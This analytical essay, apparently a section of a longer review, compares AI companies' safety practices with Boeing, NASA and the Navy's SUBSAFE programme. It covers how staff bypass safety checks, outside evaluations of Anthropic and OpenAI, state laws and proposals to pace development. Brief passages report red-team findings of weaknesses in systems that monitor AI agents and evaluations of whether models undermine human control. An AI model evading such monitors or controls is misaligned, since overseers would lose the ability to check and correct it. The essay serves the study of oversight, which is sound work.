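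AI developers never had a strict regulator, so "erosion" is the wrong word for the fourth mechanism. The comparison with Boeing is still useful because it shows what can happen when a company does much of its regulator's work.

### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

An aircraft manufacturer needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before American airlines can fly a new model. Under delegated certification, the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the safety analysis on the agency's behalf. They know the design better than most government engineers could, but their employer loses money if they delay approval.

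When Airbus announced a rival aircraft, Boeing modified the 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. If the FAA approved the modified plane as a variant of the 737, airlines would avoid costly simulator training for their pilots. Boeing therefore had a commercial reason to treat each change as minor.

The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing first designed it to act only in the rare situations when the nose pointed steeply upwards. During development, the company expanded the software's authority and made it rely on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data, and the pilots could not override it.

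Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing employees acting for the FAA did much of the certification work. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled concerns raised by their own engineers.

AI developers have even more control over their own approval than Boeing did. Boeing's employees acted for a regulator that could withhold its approval, whereas an AI developer writes the standard, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. In the most convincing part of their comparison, Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate these models mainly by building them, so outsiders fall further behind each year.

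However, delegation does not usually lead to a crash. The FAA reportedly trusted Boeing because they had worked together for decades, generally with success, so the same arrangement had also produced many safe aircraft.

### Three failures and no comparison group

Barkett and colleagues partly concede this weakness. They selected the three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they write that "consistency is not proof". They still conclude that AI companies are predisposed to fail, which three failures can't establish. They would also need to study organisations that had the same four mechanisms and did not fail.

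One proposed test of whether a company is learning or normalising deviance looks at when and how it revises its safety policy, which doesn't require waiting for a disaster. If the company is learning, its revisions should respond to new safety information and make thresholds clearer or stricter. If it is normalising deviance, the revisions should follow competitive events and make the policy more permissive.

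This is a good idea, but the cases so far are ambiguous. Anthropic cited both competitors and the uncertain science of evaluation when it changed its policy in February 2026. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after a serious incident, but following it had also just become expensive.

Timing alone won't show whether competition prompted a revision, because competitive events are so frequent. If rivals released a major model every two weeks, half of all revisions made on random dates would fall within a week after a release. Researchers would have to compare the actual share with that baseline, and judge separately whether each revision increased or reduced public protection.

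### How AI differs from shuttles and aircraft

A group can only normalise a deviation if it has a standard to deviate from. NASA required a backup seal, so anyone who read the waiver could see that the booster joint didn't meet the requirement. AI has no settled standard for how long a test of dangerous capabilities should last or how hard testers should try to draw out a model's best performance. Barkett and colleagues argue that, without a mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. If they are right, AI developers take no fewer shortcuts than other companies, but their shortcuts are harder for outsiders to notice.

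The worst harms from AI also have no accident record, so nobody can use one to settle a dispute about how likely they are. NASA's shuttle program eventually had such a record. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, gives the chance of losing a shuttle as 1 in 100,000 according to NASA's managers and 1 in 100 according to its engineers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or one in 67.5, so the engineers were much closer.

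Suppose developers had made 40 major releases without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same risk. With 95% confidence, this record would rule out only risks above about 7% per release. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such releases. Newer models are also more capable, so the safety of earlier models is a poor guide to how safe they are. Staff who skip a test for a rare catastrophe will almost certainly see nothing go wrong, which makes the shortcut harder to notice and probably more tempting.

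Many AI controls are software, which should make bypass less likely. A program can block an action until someone has completed a check. Nobody could set up a meeting like the one before the *Challenger* launch so that it couldn't continue without a safety specialist. A program can also log every use, which makes a skipped step easier to notice if someone reads the logs.

But staff at an AI developer are unusually good at changing software, and often have a legitimate reason to do so. Logs can also look complete even when staff have bypassed a check, as they did when nurses scanned copied barcodes. And software can't make executives' most important decision, which is whether the test results are good enough to go ahead.

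Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that people in AI think much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. This probably helps, but the engineers interviewed at Manchester knew the risks too and felt unable to act on them.

### Cheaper checks and checks that staff can't skip

Reducing what people lose by doing a safety check has the best experimental support of any remedy. In the simulated plant at Bochum, people broke the safety rule less than half as often when following it didn't reduce their pay. The barcode research supports the same approach, because many nurses skipped scans when the equipment made scanning slow.

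AI companies have started to make human approval less burdensome, for example by using sandboxes to reduce the number of approval prompts. Developers could do the same for monitoring. A research team has a reason to ask for an exemption when monitoring uses up its own computing allocation. Covering monitoring from a central budget would remove that reason without changing the company's total cost.

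A second approach is to make the check impossible to skip. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers several controls of this kind, including sandboxes, software that blocks certain actions during internal use, and reviews of code changes. It also covers a review before staff start using a model internally.

Electronic logbooks show that a control built into equipment can greatly reduce violations of the rule it enforces. Such a control tends to fail when the equipment leaves no safe way to do the job, which was true of many of the German machines on which operators had bypassed the guards. An AI developer that blocks risky experiments therefore also needs to provide a safe place to run them, or researchers will look for a way around the block.

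Some emergencies justify overriding a safety control, as when surgeons skip the instrument count to save a life. The person who needs the override should not be the only one who can grant it, and each use should leave a record.

### Monitoring and its blind spots

Hand-washing badges and truck logbooks both made people follow the monitored rule more often, but small trucking firms then received more citations for unsafe driving. Something similar could happen at an AI company that records only whether testers completed each evaluation. Testers short of time could complete every evaluation but give the model fewer attempts at each task, and the log would not show the difference. The company should therefore also record how many attempts testers allowed and how long they spent examining the results.

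The monitoring system should be tested too. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026 in which outside testers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the internal systems that monitor AI agents, first at Anthropic and later at OpenAI. The testers found several new vulnerabilities at each company. Both companies deserve credit for inviting them, but the results mean that a lack of alerts was weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed.

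### SUBSAFE and the power to stop work

After the submarine USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the US Navy created the SUBSAFE programme to certify that a submarine's hull will keep the water out. Its principles include a questioning attitude, continual training, and a management structure with checks and balances, so that the people responsible for the schedule do not decide alone whether a submarine is safe. *Reflections on safety* reports that the Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since the programme began.

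The Navy lost USS *Scorpion* in 1968. According to the essay, the submarine had no certificate because of schedule pressure and a lack of commitment to the new safety culture. But investigators never established for certain why *Scorpion* sank, so a certificate might not have saved it. Submarines and their crews also changed in many other ways over the following decades. The record is good evidence that an organisation under military pressure can maintain a strict control for decades, but we can't infer much from it about how many submarines the programme saved or which part of it mattered most.

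Barkett and colleagues want something similar for AI, a safety unit that could delay or halt a release without being overruled by the managers who want to ship it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given a safety unit that authority, since senior executives make the final decision at both.

Formal authority wouldn't be enough for a safety unit. The car workers were allowed to stop the assembly line but didn't dare to. The unit also needs a budget that managers can't cut after an unwelcome decision, and it must expect to be wrong sometimes. If it stops ten releases and nine were safe, that may still be a good record if the tenth would have caused serious harm, but the nine delays will be much easier to see than the harm prevented.

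### Protecting staff who report

A whistleblower brought Daihatsu's falsified tests to light, and the public learned about Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India from a former OpenAI employee. Staff can reveal bypasses that cause no accident and leave no gap in a log. Barkett and colleagues recommend copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people in aviation report problems anonymously and without blame, so others can learn from the reports.

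The evidence for this remedy consists mostly of examples, and legal protection covers only part of what staff fear. A law can forbid a company to dismiss someone for reporting a skipped test, but it will do less for a person whose colleagues feel accused, like the Australian nurses who treated signing without watching as a sign of respect. Anonymity is also fragile in a specialised team, because if only six people knew that a test had ended early, the manager has at most six people to suspect.

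### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving this access to a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic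 can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish.

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report under weaker terms. In May, it judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026).

A second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), followed on 20 October. It assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers called it relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

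Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

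The reason earlier models were safe matters for the comparison with NASA. If they were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to do serious harm, their record is no reason to relax the controls on more capable ones.

METR had much better access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took about half a person-year.

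In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This is a serious limit, but METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

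The August risk report also lists an update to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. An evaluator looking for a relaxed rule therefore has to check whether the threshold changed as well as whether a model crossed it.

### Narrower access at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

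Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six to spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods for controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily and the partners were credible.

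Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the assessment's scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

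Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the original agreement. But the dispute shows why Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers of a favourable report might assume that the evaluators had seen everything.

### Whether the evaluators can detect a bypass

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator METR is not a real check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

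METR's published criticism of Anthropic partly answers the first point, since reviewers friendly to the company could easily have been less critical. METR's staffing may also improve, as it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. The objection about authority is much stronger. A bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR can only publish its findings, and only while Anthropic gives it access.

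Another limitation is that most of this work examines models rather than the people who bypass controls. Apollo would study whether models resist control, and Transluce whether OpenAI's tests measure the right behaviour. Transluce might notice a superficial test, but neither organisation has the task of finding out whether managers shortened a test to meet a launch date. Amodei's pledge to have evaluators verify safety practices comes closer to doing this. To fulfil it, the evaluators would need to see project schedules and earlier drafts of policies and talk privately with staff, as well as have access to the models.

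### Duties under new laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require some reporting from developers of the most capable models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two laws as they stood in January 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the developers it covers | No register | Developers must register |
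| Reporting a safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Protection for staff who report | Yes, for covered employees | None |
| Use of models inside the company | Quarterly summaries | Quarterly summaries |
| Independent verification | None | None |

The last row of the table matters most for whether staff bypass safety controls. Both laws require confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying test data, so an official who reads a summary probably cannot tell whether testers had six weeks or one. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

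The European Union's code of practice explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It requires detailed reports on models that go on the market, and reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life. For systems used only inside a company, Kwon and Casper found that the main document is a high-level safety framework. Developers must reassess a model when it changes materially, but they decide which changes are material. A team with a deadline has a reason to decide that a change is not material, much as Boeing had with MCAS.

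Laws that hold companies to their own published policies can also encourage them to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had created a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin said the framework contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company gains flexibility by leaving commitments out. A legal minimum would avoid this problem, but legislators would first have to decide what counts as adequate testing.

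### When more procedures mean more to bypass

Every remedy that adds a procedure also adds something staff can bypass. Suppose a team has 40 hours for safety checks before a launch, enough for its four ten-hour checks. A new rule adds two more ten-hour checks without moving the launch date. The team now has 60 hours of work to do in 40, so it must skip two checks or shorten each by a third. If the new checks are less useful than the old ones, the model may end up with less protection than before.

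In Barkett and colleagues' theory, organisations drift while following their rules, so new rules alone are unlikely to stop the drift. But some of their recommendations would take up staff time. They want companies to answer every safety objection in writing and to imagine, before each release, how it could lead to disaster.

Stix and colleagues recommend several layers of protection for the internal use of AI, so that one layer can catch what another misses. This is sensible if the layers are independent. But Rasmussen worried that each group would relax because it was counting on the others, and that nobody would notice how little protection remained.

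One reply is that a company can automate a new check, so that it uses computing time instead of staff time. Another is to remove an old check for each new one. For that, the company must know which checks matter most, which the Australian nurse wanted her hospital to tell her.

A written procedure is also useful even when people sometimes break it. If a policy requires six weeks of testing and a team does two, an auditor can ask what happened to the other four. Without the requirement, the auditor would have no standard to compare the two weeks with. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit the number of procedures and give staff time to follow them, but not to abolish them.

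### Proposals to pace development

Reducing the pressure itself would make every other remedy easier, and it may be getting more urgent. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. If the estimate is right, a four-week delay for safety testing now holds up as much progress as an eight-week delay did then, so a company that cares about its position in the race has more reason to avoid it.

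One company can slow down alone for a while. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed a model release, citing a safety review, the same week it announced a slower pace of development. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, which is why many people in the industry want a common rule.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

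A compulsory wait before using a new model would reduce the incentive to skip tests. Without a wait, a developer that skips a 20-day test can start using the model 20 days earlier. With a 60-day wait, skipping the test saves no time, because the developer can't use the model until day 60 either way. The pressure would return if testers found a problem on day 50 that took a month to fix, and the wait would not relieve pressure from a public launch date. Still, this is the only proposal here that removes the reward for rushing instead of trying to catch people who rush. Nobody has tested it, and the closest evidence comes from experiments like the one at Bochum.

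Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders are ready to verify such commitments. She points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom make risk claims precise enough to check.

Verifying a waiting period should be easier, since an inspector can count days without measuring risk, but it is hard to decide when the count begins. As Kwon and Casper note, companies can keep changing a model that they use internally, without the distinct versions that customers would expect. A developer in a hurry could argue that its latest model is only a small update of one that has already completed the waiting period. The law would therefore need to define what counts as a new model before any company has a deadline that depends on the definition.
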